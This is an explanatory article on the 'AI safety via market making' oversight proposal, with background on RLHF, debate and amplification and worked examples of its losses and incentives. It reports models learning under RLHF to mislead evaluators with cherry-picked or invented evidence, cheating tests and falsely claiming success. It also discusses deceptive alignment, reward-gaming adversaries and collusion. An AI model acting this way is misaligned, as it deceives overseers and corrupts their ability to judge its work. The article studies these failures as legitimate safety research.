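# AI safety via market making: training a model to predict what a judge will believe after hearing every argument

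## Background: judging answers that the judge cannot check

AI safety via market making is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions whose answers its human supervisors cannot check. Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes it as the problem of rewarding a model accurately when the people scoring its work are few, short of time or less capable than the model.

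### When approval is the training signal

A model learns from a training signal, which measures how well it has just done. In Go the rules supply this signal, but for most useful work a person has to. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to imitate the raters, and then adjust the first model until the second scores it highly. This works as long as the ratings track quality. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) pointed to tasks where they do not, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, which a person can neither perform nor reliably grade. Developers then tend to fall back on a proxy such as user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with long-term benefit to society.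 But a system trained to maximise satisfaction may earn high ratings more easily by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating users than by helping them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect under ordinary training, with no planted incentive to deceive. One small language model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices, while another wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes to judge each program. After RLHF, they approved of the reading answers 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and of the programs 14.3 points more often, but correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong reading answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model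 had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence.

The programming result deserves less weight, because the reward there was for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, a stand-in for what evaluators usually check. In both tasks, the evaluators were weak because of the time limit. Given an afternoon, many of them would have got the answers right, and the researchers had correct labels to check their judgments against. Nobody has such labels for a question that no one can answer, so the same failure would go unmeasured there.

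*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good deal of AI safety research also depends on judgements that cannot be checked against a known answer, such as what an experiment on a small model implies about a larger one. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and training on approval makes this worse because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper's evidence about existing models is more modest. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many errors like these fairly easily, but the concern is that they could not do so on harder tasks.

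The difficulty remains when a model replaces the human rater. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model trained against an automated judge that has no reference solution can learn to make its wrong answers more convincing without becoming more accurate.

### Debate

If a judge cannot find the flaw in an answer, a second model may be able to point it out. Debate is based on this idea, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates with the question of where to go on vacation.

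Two models debate where to travel. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the human judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now favours Alice. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one model gives up because it no longer expects any further statement to change the judge's mind. The judge picks the winner, and the reward is zero-sum. After enough training, the developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answers, because a model that expects a capable opponent does best to open with an answer it can defend.

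The judge should stop hearing arguments only when nothing left unsaid would change the verdict. Feeling certain is not enough, since the judge in this example might have felt certain about Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training should teach the debaters to be honest, but otherwise the same training produces two expert persuaders. Irving and his co-authors treated the claim as empirical and discussed how it might fail. For example, people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which a debater could exploit.

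"AI safety via debate" tested debate on a small task, in which a weak image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. That is a large gain, but neither player could lie about the colour of a pixel, whereas debaters who use sentences can make false claims.

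Tests with language models have given mixed results. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge the answers of stronger ones on code and logic problems. The judge heard either from the answering model alone or from that model and a critic. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but this is a plausible hypothesis.

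### Amplification and HCH

Amplification replaces the opponent with assistants that help the human. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained it with the same holiday question in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. Suppose the person deciding can consult copies of a model. One copy gets the sub-question "What do flights to each place cost?" and another gets "Where can I go with the passport I have?" The person reads both replies and chooses a destination. Training then teaches the model to produce by itself, in a single step, the answer that the person reached with the copies' help. In the next round, each copy is a little more capable, so the person can give them harder sub-questions.

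Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to the model M. Training moves M towards Amp(M), which improves as M does. The idealised end of this process is called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". HCH is a human who can ask sub-questions of copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same, without end. Since the resulting tree contains only people trying to give a good answer, the hope is that its conclusions would be far better informed than any one person's and no less trustworthy.

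The approach depends on whether hard questions can be broken into pieces that a person can handle. The original experiments could not test this, because Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and had a hand-written program split them up instead of a human. In this setup, the model learned the puzzles almost as fast as it did from the true answers, which shows that training can be stable even though its target keeps changing.

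Bowkis and colleagues raise a further doubt, which also applies to debate. Some of the pieces will still be hard to judge, and if the answers to the pieces are probabilities that share a source of error, there is no simple rule for combining them. For example, ten reassuring findings that all depend on the same mistaken assumption provide about as much evidence as one.

### Two tools from economics

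Like debate, market making uses models that argue and a human who judges, but it replaces the contest between two answers with a forecast of what the judge will believe after hearing every argument. The forecasting method comes from the study of betting markets.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a given event happens. Suppose the contract for rain on Friday costs 60 cents. A trader who thinks the chance of rain is 75% expects to make 15 cents per contract and buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 40% sells. Hanson (2003) explains in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that one can therefore read the price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability. By then, the Iowa Electronic Market had been more accurate than major opinion polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons.

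Traders need someone to trade with, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. A market maker solves this by always offering to buy or sell at a quoted price. The market maker, which can be a program, revises the quote after each trade. If people are buying, the price was probably too low. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes how traders eventually have no wish to move the price further, at least until new information arrives. A settled price therefore suggests that nobody in the market knows anything that would make it worth betting against.

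In market making, the event being predicted is a person's opinion, which the participants can change by arguing, whereas trading does not affect Friday's weather.

The second tool is a way of paying a single forecaster. The payment can't simply be proportional to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, because that rewards exaggeration. For example, a forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely earns on average 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%.

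A proper scoring rule is one under which the honest report has the best expected score. The logarithmic rule, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is the one that matters here. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome. Scores are zero at best and otherwise negative, so closer to zero is better. For the same forecaster, with natural logarithms:

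| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at a true belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of rain scores slightly higher if it rains but much lower if it does not. In general, if the forecaster believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*, the expected score is *p* log *r* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*). Its slope with respect to *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above it, so the expected score is highest when *r* = *p*. This assumes that the report does not affect the outcome. With its sign reversed, this scoring rule is the standard loss for training language models to predict text.

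Even an honest forecast of a person's opinion is only as good as the opinion, so alignment researchers distinguish two ways a training scheme can go wrong. A training objective is outer aligned if a model that pursued it perfectly would do what its designers want. Rewarding approval on questions the rater cannot check is an outer alignment failure. A model is inner aligned if it actually pursues the objective that training rewarded, rather than another goal that produced the same behaviour during training. A model that behaves well in training only so that its developers will deploy it is not inner aligned.

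In the 2020 online post *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger proposed market making as a variant of debate. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a human judge will finally believe about a question. A second model, the adversary, is rewarded for producing arguments that change the forecast. When no argument changes the forecast any more, it is the answer, and the developers keep only the predictor.

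## The training procedure, step by step

The simplest version of market making handles yes-or-no questions and needs two models and one person. Hubinger thought developers could probably make both models by training existing language models further, although in *AI safety via market making* he left open how well that would work. Training consists of many runs, each on a single question.

### The loop

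At the start of a run the transcript contains only the question. Let t count the rounds, starting from 0.

1. The predictor reads the transcript and states pₜ, its probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. The adversary reads the same transcript and writes an argument that should move the prediction as far from pₜ as possible, in either direction.
3. The argument joins the transcript, t goes up by one, and the loop returns to step 1.
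4. When the prediction stops moving, or after a set number of rounds, the loop ends. The judge reads the whole transcript and states a final belief p\*, which is also a probability.

The prediction pₜ is a forecast of what the judge will believe after hearing every argument, not the judge's opinion at round t, so it should already allow for arguments that nobody has made yet. Suppose the adversary opens with a striking point that has an equally good rebuttal. A judge who stopped reading there might be 90% convinced, but a good predictor would hardly change its forecast, because the rebuttal is likely to come later.

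The person gives a verdict only after all the arguments have been made. Until then, the adversary tries to change the output of a model that predicts the person's judgment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe market making as a single debater trying to change the belief of a judge, but they use "judge" loosely to mean this learned predictor.

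Hubinger later corrected step 2. The adversary originally received only the transcript and the current prediction, pₜ, but in the corrected version it can also ask the predictor any question. This lets it test an argument before committing to it, by checking what the predictor would output if the transcript contained that argument. It can also quote the predictor's answer to a different question as part of its case. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger's follow-up post, depends on arguments that quote such answers, which an adversary that knew only pₜ could not make.

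### When to stop

Hubinger's post gives no exact test for whether the prediction has stopped moving. In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with prompted models and no human judge. They ended the loop when the highest and lowest of the last three predictions were at most 0.2 apart, or after ten predictions. This test is loose enough that a sequence of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.59 would pass, even though the forecast has gone from "probably no" to "probably yes" and is still climbing. A stricter threshold would catch this, but it would require more rounds and give the judge a longer transcript to read.

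The stopping rule also affects what the predictor learns. If every run ends after five rounds, the predictor learns to forecast what the judge thinks after five arguments. On a hard question, the judge's view at that point may reflect background and temperament more than the merits. A reader raised this problem in the comments on Hubinger's post, and Hubinger replied that he had in mind stopping once the predictions converge. The reader had also asked about discarding questions that take too long to converge. This would keep the labels clean, but the predictor would get no training on the questions people find hardest to settle. Both ideas assume that the predictions usually do settle, which is far from obvious.

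### The two losses

A loss is a number that training pushes down. The predictor's loss in round t is

−p\* log pₜ − (1 − p\*) log(1 − pₜ).

This loss is the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed and one adjustment. It uses the judge's probability, p\*, because market making has no observed outcome to score against. If the judge is 30% sure the answer is yes, the loss adds 30% of the penalty for a yes to 70% of the penalty for a no. As in the rain forecaster calculation, with p\* as the true probability, the loss is lowest when pₜ equals p\*.

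The predictor often cannot determine p\* in advance. Because the loss is a weighted sum in which p\* supplies the weights, the best forecast is the average of the values p\* might take. If the judge is equally likely to end up at 0.10 or 0.90, the predictor should output 0.50. It should also output 0.50 if the judge will certainly finish undecided, so a user who sees 0.50 cannot tell these cases apart.

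The adversary's loss in round t is

−|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|,

so its reward is the distance that its argument moved the prediction. The direction makes no difference, and neither the truth of the argument nor the judge's final belief appears in the formula. The reason for paying for movement comes from the market analogy: a trader profits from moving a price that was wrong.

Each loss covers a single round. Hubinger stresses that both models must minimize only the current round's loss, because an adversary that planned ahead could reduce its total loss by revealing its information in small pieces.

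### A run with numbers

Suppose the question is whether an old bridge can safely carry a city's new, heavier buses. The predictor starts at 0.60. The adversary points out that the engineers designed the bridge for twice the weight of such a bus, and the prediction rises to 0.85. The adversary then cites an inspection that found deep corrosion in the main girders, and the prediction drops to 0.30. Its third argument, that the buses will seldom be full, raises the prediction only to 0.32. The developers stop the loop because this change is so small. The judge reads the three arguments and gives a final belief of 0.30.

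| Round | Prediction | Adversary's reward for its next argument | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.377 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.32 | no further argument | 0.612 |

The adversary got its largest reward for overturning a forecast that its own first argument had raised. The predictor did worst when it forecast 0.85, because it relied on the design weight without allowing for the corrosion.

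The exact forecast of 0.30 still has a loss of 0.611. No forecast can do better in this run, because the judge ends up unsure and the loss includes a term for each possible answer. If the judge had finished at 0.01, an exact forecast would have had a loss of only 0.056. A predictor that could influence the judge would therefore lower its loss by making the judge more certain. The judge does not see the predictions, but the adversary does and picks its arguments in response, so the predictor can have some influence, and the training has to keep it from exploiting this.

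Training scores all four predictions against the same target, p\* = 0.30, including the one the predictor made before reading any arguments. Its best forecast was therefore 0.30 every time. Forecasting 0.30 all four times would have cut its total loss from about 3.4 to about 2.4, and the adversary's three arguments would have earned no reward. Over many runs, training pushes the predictor towards accounting for the corrosion before anyone mentions it.

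It can do so only if it knows about the corrosion or can work out that an inspection would probably find some. Suppose a predictor can't distinguish this bridge from a sound one, and the judge ends at 0.30 on half of such questions and at 0.90 on the other half. Its best opening forecast is then 0.60, where the predictor in the example began. Training on the judge's final beliefs can teach a model to use what it knows, but it can't tell the model what is in an inspection report it has never seen. The example also holds the judge's final belief fixed. The adversary would make different arguments against a better predictor, and the judge might then reach a different final belief.

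The last argument of a run needs separate treatment because the adversary's reward compares two predictions, and the loop may end before the predictor has responded to that argument. Hubinger says the developers can either use the judge's final belief in place of the missing prediction or run the predictor once more on the full transcript. In the bridge example, the argument about half-empty buses earns |0.30 − 0.30| = 0 with the judge's final belief and |0.32 − 0.30| = 0.02 with an extra prediction.

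Whether developers need the extra prediction depends on how they train the adversary. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, which a person can supply. Other methods calculate how a slight change in the adversary's output would change the loss, which requires differentiating through whatever produced the final number. Developers can differentiate through a neural network but not through a person, so these methods need the extra prediction.

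### Questions with more than two answers

A model that gives only the probability that the answer is yes is of limited use. Hubinger points out that it would certainly get some answers wrong, and the user would have no explanation to check. He therefore extends the scheme to open questions, such as what the city should do about the bridge.

The predictor now gives a probability distribution over every final answer the judge might write. Language models can already represent such a distribution, because they assign a probability to each possible next word. If a model gives "Close" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "it" a probability of 0.4 as the next, then an answer beginning "Close it" has a probability of 0.2. The loop is the same as before, except that the judge ends by writing an answer instead of stating a number.

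The predictor's loss in each round is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the judge's actual answer. The loss is 0.51 if that probability was 60% and 3.00 if it was 5%. The adversary's reward has to measure how far an argument moved a whole distribution, which can no longer be done by subtracting one probability from another. Hubinger uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts outcomes that follow another. To calculate it, one multiplies each answer's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then adds up the results.

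Suppose the judge has only three possible answers, and the adversary has just produced the inspection report:

| Judge's answer | Old probability | New probability | New × log(new ÷ old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair it | 0.70 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Replace it | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Close it | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.49 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.20** |

The adversary earns 1.20, the divergence between the two distributions. If the new distribution is right, the old forecast would lose 2.15 on average and the new one 0.95. This difference is the extra loss from keeping the old forecast. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on their order, so changing from the new distribution back to the old one would earn 0.81.

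This reward favours different arguments from the yes-or-no version. Under the absolute difference, moving a prediction from 0.01 to 0.50 earns as much as moving it from 0.50 to 0.99. The KL divergence is about 1.61 for the first change and 0.64 for the second, so the adversary earns the most by sharply raising a probability that the predictor had put near zero. In the original bridge run, the corrosion argument earned about twice as much as the argument about design weight. With the KL divergence, the ratio would have been about five to one.

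Using texts instead of single probabilities also creates a problem, because the formula treats two answers as different whenever their wording differs. If the adversary asked the judge to reply in French, and the judge would comply, nearly all the probability would move to new texts and the adversary would earn a large reward, even though the judge's opinion of the bridge had not changed. Developers could group answers by meaning before comparing them, but they would then have to rely on the grouping method.

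Gho and colleagues tested only questions with two possible answers, but they suggest using a probability distribution for broader tasks. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends the scheme from forecasts to decisions in general and changes how it rewards information.

### What the developers keep

After training, the developers deploy the predictor and discard the adversary. Hubinger's reason is that the adversary has a highly unstable objective. Whenever it finds an argument that moves the prediction, training teaches the predictor to expect that argument, which then stops earning reward. The adversary has to look for whatever the current predictor still misses. If training succeeds, every argument earns zero reward, so the adversary is left with no reliable skill.

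The adversary is essential during training. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger notes that the adversary earns nothing at the equilibrium, but its presence rules out the wrong equilibria. If the predictor drifted to a wrong forecast, some argument would change that forecast, and the adversary could again earn a reward by making that argument.

The user of the finished system types in a question and gets the forecast that the predictor makes before seeing any arguments. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a single number. For an open question, it is a text drawn from the distribution of answers that the judge might give after hearing everything. This is fast because the loop doesn't have to run again, but the user doesn't see the arguments. A user who asks about the bridge might read "Close it" without learning about the girders. The user could ask for the reasons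 as a further open question and would receive a prediction of the explanation that the judge would write, which may well be useful but is also a forecast that the user has to trust.

### What a training question costs

Each run requires one human judgement. The judge reads the question and all the arguments, then states one probability or writes one answer. That response is the target for every prediction in the run, so in the bridge case the predictor gets four training examples from one judgement. The adversary's rewards need no human labour unless the developers use the judge's final belief to score the last argument.

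Most of the effort goes into the judge's reading. After ten rounds, the judge has up to ten arguments to weigh against one another, and market making is meant for questions where this is hard. A hurried judge would produce a worse p\*, which the predictor would then learn to forecast.

The developers also cannot collect all the judgements at the start and reuse them throughout training, because the opening prediction should anticipate the arguments that the current adversary would make, and those change as training goes on. If the adversary discovers the inspection report after a judge has reached a final belief without reading about the corrosion, that belief is the wrong target for the opening prediction, and someone has to judge the question again. The old judgement is still a good label for a prediction made from the same complete transcript that the judge read.

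## What the adversary is paid for: changing a mind

The adversary earns its reward by changing a forecast, whether or not its arguments are true. Anyone defending market making therefore has to explain why rewarding these changes should lead to a good forecast. Katja Grace had already given such an explanation for human experts, and Hubinger noticed the resemblance while working on market making.

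### Paying an untrusted expert

Grace's short post *How to buy a truth from a liar* is about someone who wants to buy the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to follow a certain plan. An expert has plenty of evidence, but the buyer doesn't trust the expert to show all of it. The buyer can verify that each piece is real, but this is little help because an expert who chooses what to show can probably make a case for either answer. The buyer also can't offer a bonus for the truth, because they would need to know the answer already to pay it correctly.

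Grace proposes paying the expert every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. An expert who stops while the buyer holds the wrong conclusion misses a payment, because handing over all the remaining evidence would have changed the buyer's mind once more. The most profitable strategy must therefore leave the buyer with the right conclusion.

Suppose a city official thinks the old bridge is safe for the new buses, and hires a consultant who is paid each time the official's mind changes. The consultant has the original design papers, an inspection report describing deep corrosion, and a later certificate showing that a contractor replaced the corroded girders. If the consultant shows the certificate first, the inspection report will no longer alarm the official, and the consultant earns nothing. The consultant earns more by showing the inspection report first, which convinces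 the official that the bridge is unsafe, and then the certificate, which reverses that belief and earns a second payment. The consultant has no reason to show the design papers, because they would only confirm what the official now believes. The official ends up with the right answer, but spends some time believing the wrong one because that earns the consultant more.

In this argument, the "right" conclusion is the one this buyer would draw from all the expert's evidence. The argument also assumes that the order of the evidence doesn't affect the buyer's final conclusion. Grace thinks the buyer only needs some chance of changing their mind on seeing all the evidence. That gives the expert a reason to continue, but a buyer who responds to evidence only occasionally will often end up wrong.

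The payments also have to matter more to the expert than any benefit from misleading the buyer. The buyer is tempted to listen to everything and never admit to a change of mind, which would get them the truth without paying. Grace's remedy is for the buyer to promise to act on their official belief when the period ends, or to bet on it, so that hiding a change of mind would mean acting or betting on a belief they no longer hold.

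Market making avoids this last problem because the developers calculate the reward from the predictor's outputs, so nobody has to admit anything. But it drops Grace's assumption that the evidence is genuine, since the adversary could describe an inspection that never happened. Without that assumption, Grace's argument shows only that the most profitable strategy ends where no further statement, true or false, would change the listener's mind. Hubinger hopes to deter such lies with cross-examination, in which the adversary questions a saved copy of itself about an earlier claim.

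### Betting on the judge's verdict

Paul Christiano proposed in *Of arguments and wagers* (2014, reposted 2020) that experts who disagree should bet on what a judge will believe. In his example, Alice and Bob disagree about whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Both want to convince Judy, who has less time and background knowledge than they do. Judy asks each of them to stake $100 on her verdict. If either refuses, she can treat the question as settled and save her time. If both accept, she hears the arguments, and the person she agrees with wins the bet.

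Judy can learn more from the odds. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of convincing her, so each is willing to risk $200 to win $100. Judy can take the other side of both bets. If Alice convinces her, she pays Alice $100 and collects $200 from Bob, and if Bob convinces her, the payments are reversed. She earns $100 either way, so the money gives her no reason to favour one of them. Christiano would have her keep raising the stakes until the experts offer nearly the same odds or her profit is large enough to pay for her time. If their odds nearly match, she learns, without hearing the argument, how likely she would be to believe Alice.

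Betting on parts of an argument could save much more time. Suppose Alice and Bob are arguing about how many trees there are in North America, and Judy knows nothing about the subject. They first divide the total by country. If Bob lies about the United States, Alice bets against his figure, and they split the country at the Mississippi. They keep dividing until they disagree about the trees on a single hill, which Judy can check. Bob can foresee this, so he should be unwilling to bet much on the lie.

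For long arguments, Christiano replaces dollars with points that stand for minutes of Judy's attention. If there are N comparable claims, the stake on each should be at most 1/√N of the pool, or luck would matter too much. With 100 claims, each stake can be a tenth of the pool, so the experts can back claims that would together take ten times as long to examine as Judy has agreed to spend.

A commenter objected that the odds would depend on which expert could afford to take more risk. Christiano replied that the scheme needs only someone willing to risk the value of Judy's time. The commenter also pointed out that when a question has more than two possible answers, Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano largely accepted this. His scheme works if one expert argues for the truth, and he was counting on some experts wanting to do so because it is the truth.

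In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, Christiano imagines having ten AI programs as capable as a person, of which one or two are probably helpful and the rest may be malicious. The programs propose actions, challenge one another's proposals and bet points on what he would believe after hearing them out. If the arguments work, the helpful programs should win points from the malicious ones. He notes that if all the programs aim only to win points, collusion becomes a significant concern.

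Market making does not need an honest expert, because the same adversary argues for whichever answer the forecast rates too low. This also avoids a problem with rewarding a critic only for finding fault. In *Adversarial collaboration*, a post based partly on discussions with Grace, Christiano considers rewarding one team for proposing ideas that he thinks are good, and another for convincing him that they aren't. A critic much smarter than the first team might always find some fault, and might also use emotional appeals or threats. He suggests allowing rebuttals and declaring some contests a tie. In market making, the adversary earns the same reward for moving the judge's belief in either direction, so it has no lasting incentive to find fault. If its first argument exaggerates a danger, it can earn its next reward by correcting the exaggeration, unless the predictor has already allowed for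 the correction.

### The adversary as a trader

Hubinger arrived at this payment by considering a prediction market whose traders can affect the event they are betting on. For example, a short seller can make money by betting against a company and then publishing a damaging report about it.

Suppose the market price of an event is p. A "yes" share costs $p and pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" share costs $(1 − p) and pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader has a budget B, which is too small to move the price by buying, but can take an action that changes the event's probability from p to pₐ.

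If the action raises the probability, the trader should first buy B/p "yes" shares. Each will be worth pₐ on average, so the expected return is B·pₐ/p. If the action lowers the probability, the trader should buy B/(1 − p) "no" shares, for an expected return of B·(1 − pₐ)/(1 − p). The trader chooses the better of the two, so the action returns

B · max(pₐ/p, (1 − pₐ)/(1 − p)).

Now suppose the event is that the judge's final answer to the question about the bridge is yes, and the actions are arguments. The price is 0.60.

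| Probability after the argument | Shares to buy | Expected return | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | No, at $0.40 | 1.75B | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | Either | 1.00B | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | Yes, at $0.60 | 1.42B | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | Yes, at $0.60 | 1.58B | 0.35 |

The trader breaks even if the argument leaves the probability at 0.60. The profit grows as the argument moves the probability further from 0.60 in either direction, which is why Hubinger could replace the formula with the absolute difference between two predictions.

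The replacement is not exact, because profit rises faster when the price moves in one direction than in the other. At a price of 0.60, "no" shares are cheaper than "yes" shares, so the trader earns 0.025B for each 0.01 the price falls and about 0.017B for each 0.01 it rises. The adversary in market making would prefer an argument that leads to 0.95 over one that leads to 0.30, because it moves the price further, but the trader would prefer the one that leads to 0.30, because it earns more.

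### What a steady price tells an observer

Suppose the price has settled at 0.30. A trader who knew of an action that would raise the probability to 0.80 could buy "yes" shares and take the action, and the price would rise. Since this isn't happening, Hubinger concludes that 0.30 is approximately the probability of the event after every available action, including those nobody has taken yet. When the actions are arguments, the steady price estimates what the judge would believe after hearing all of them, which he calls "a sort of reflective equilibrium".

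A steady price doesn't rule out a decisive argument that no trader has found. Hubinger's reasoning also covers only one further argument at a time. Two arguments may be persuasive only together, and a trader seeking immediate profit might never make the first. The adversary can avoid this problem if both fit into one message. In any case, a steady price is evidence only that the judge would stay convinced, possibly of something false.

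Grace's scheme has no forecast, which greatly changes which arguments are rewarded. Under market making, a predictor that already accounts for the repair to the girders would hardly change its forecast after reading the inspection report, so the consultant's first argument would receive almost no reward, even though the official would find it alarming.

The same applies to a lie if the predictor forecasts that a later argument will expose it. A predictor that fails to predict the refutation will change its forecast, and the adversary receives one reward for the lie and another for exposing it. Training should make such mistakes rarer, but it doesn't protect against a lie that no later argument will refute. If the judge believes a false inspection report to the end, the report changes the judge's final belief, so the predictor correctly changes its forecast and the adversary receives the full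 reward.

### Releasing evidence in small pieces

Christiano also considered Grace's scheme. According to Hubinger, he eventually decided it was untenable, because a liar who plans ahead would make the most money by splitting the information into arbitrarily small pieces.

Suppose the expert has ten documents that favour yes and ten that favour no, all of equal weight, and the buyer answers yes when the evidence is balanced. If the expert shows all twenty at once, the buyer's answer stays yes and the expert earns nothing. If the expert shows them one at a time, alternating and starting with one that favours no, every document changes the buyer's mind. The buyer pays twenty times and ends up with the answer they had at the start.

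An adversary that tries to maximise its total reward over a run has a similar incentive. It can earn more by moving the prediction one way and then back. Splitting an argument into steps that all move the prediction in the same direction doesn't help, because ten equal steps from 0.60 to 0.30 earn 0.30 in total, the same as one step. Suppose the adversary in the bridge example can use both the design weight and the corrosion from the start. Opening with the corrosion would earn 0.30, and the design weight would probably add little afterwards. Opening with the design weight earns only 0.25, but the corrosion then earns 0.55, for a total of 0.80. The adversary would therefore open with the design weight, even though it will then argue for the opposite conclusion.

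A simple model, which comes from neither Hubinger nor Christiano, gives an idea of how much reward the adversary could gain by splitting up the evidence. The prediction starts at 0.5, and all the evidence together settles the question, so the judge ends at 0 or 1. The adversary reveals the evidence in pieces that each move the prediction up or down by 1/(2k), until the prediction reaches 0 or 1. With k = 1 it reveals everything at once, and a larger k means smaller pieces.

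The model also assumes that the predictor is calibrated, meaning that when it gives a probability of 70%, the judge ends at yes 70% of the time. A calibrated prediction can't drift in a foreseeable direction, because if the next piece of evidence were expected to raise it on average, the predictor should have raised it already.

After n pieces, the average squared distance from the starting point is n/(4k²). The prediction always ends 1/2 away from where it began, so the final squared distance is 1/4. The average number of pieces is therefore k². Multiplying by the step size, 1/(2k), gives an expected total movement of k/2.

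The result is different if the adversary's reward is the KL divergence, which Hubinger uses for open questions. For a calibrated predictor, the expected reward for each piece equals the expected fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a prediction p is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Uncertainty starts at ln 2, or about 0.69, and ends at zero, so the expected rewards add up to ln 2 for every k.

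| k | Size of each step | Average number of arguments | Expected total reward, absolute difference | Expected total reward, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.69 |

The case k = 2 is small enough to check by hand. The first piece moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75, and the adversary earns 0.13. For the second piece, the adversary earns 0.29 if it settles the question and 0.14 if it returns the prediction to 0.5, where the process starts again. The adversary therefore earns about 0.35 per pair of pieces on average. Each pair has an even chance of being the last, so there are two pairs on average, and the adversary's average total is 0.69.

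The absolute difference thus rewards finer splitting without limit, while the KL divergence makes a far-sighted adversary indifferent to it, provided the predictor is calibrated. If the adversary could repeatedly move the predictor from 0.5 to 0.75 and back, each round trip would earn 0.50 under the absolute difference and 0.27 under the KL divergence, and both totals could grow without limit. A predictor early in training might well be this easy to exploit.

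In practice, the gains would be smaller than those in the table. Real evidence can't always be split as finely as the adversary likes, and no judge would read 10,000 arguments. The stopping rule also limits splitting. With steps of 0.05, the first three predictions stay within the 0.2 range that Gho and colleagues allowed, so the run would end after two arguments, with most of the evidence still unsaid and the adversary earning only 0.10. With steps of 0.25, the run would continue and the adversary would earn about 1, twice as much as by revealing everything at once.

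Hubinger's remedy is per-step myopia, which means training each model to optimize only for the current round. According to Hubinger, a myopic adversary should reveal at once all the information that pushes the prediction in its chosen direction. It would still withhold opposing evidence until the next round, because including it would weaken the current argument. Another option is to reward the adversary for what each argument finally proves to be worth.

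## Whether the predictions settle, and on what

Hubinger's central claim is that a fully trained predictor would report what the judge would think after seeing all relevant information. He calls this reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy for the state a person reaches by adjusting their principles and particular judgements until the two agree. The judge in market making has the more passive job of reading arguments that a model has chosen, but the aim is similar, to reach a belief that further argument would not overturn.

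The claim is useful only if some prediction exists that no argument would change, training finds it, and the predicted belief is true. Training might cycle without settling, or it might quickly settle on predicting a false belief. Commenters on *AI safety via market making* raised doubts about all three conditions, and Hubinger conceded much of their criticism.

### Whether a stable prediction exists

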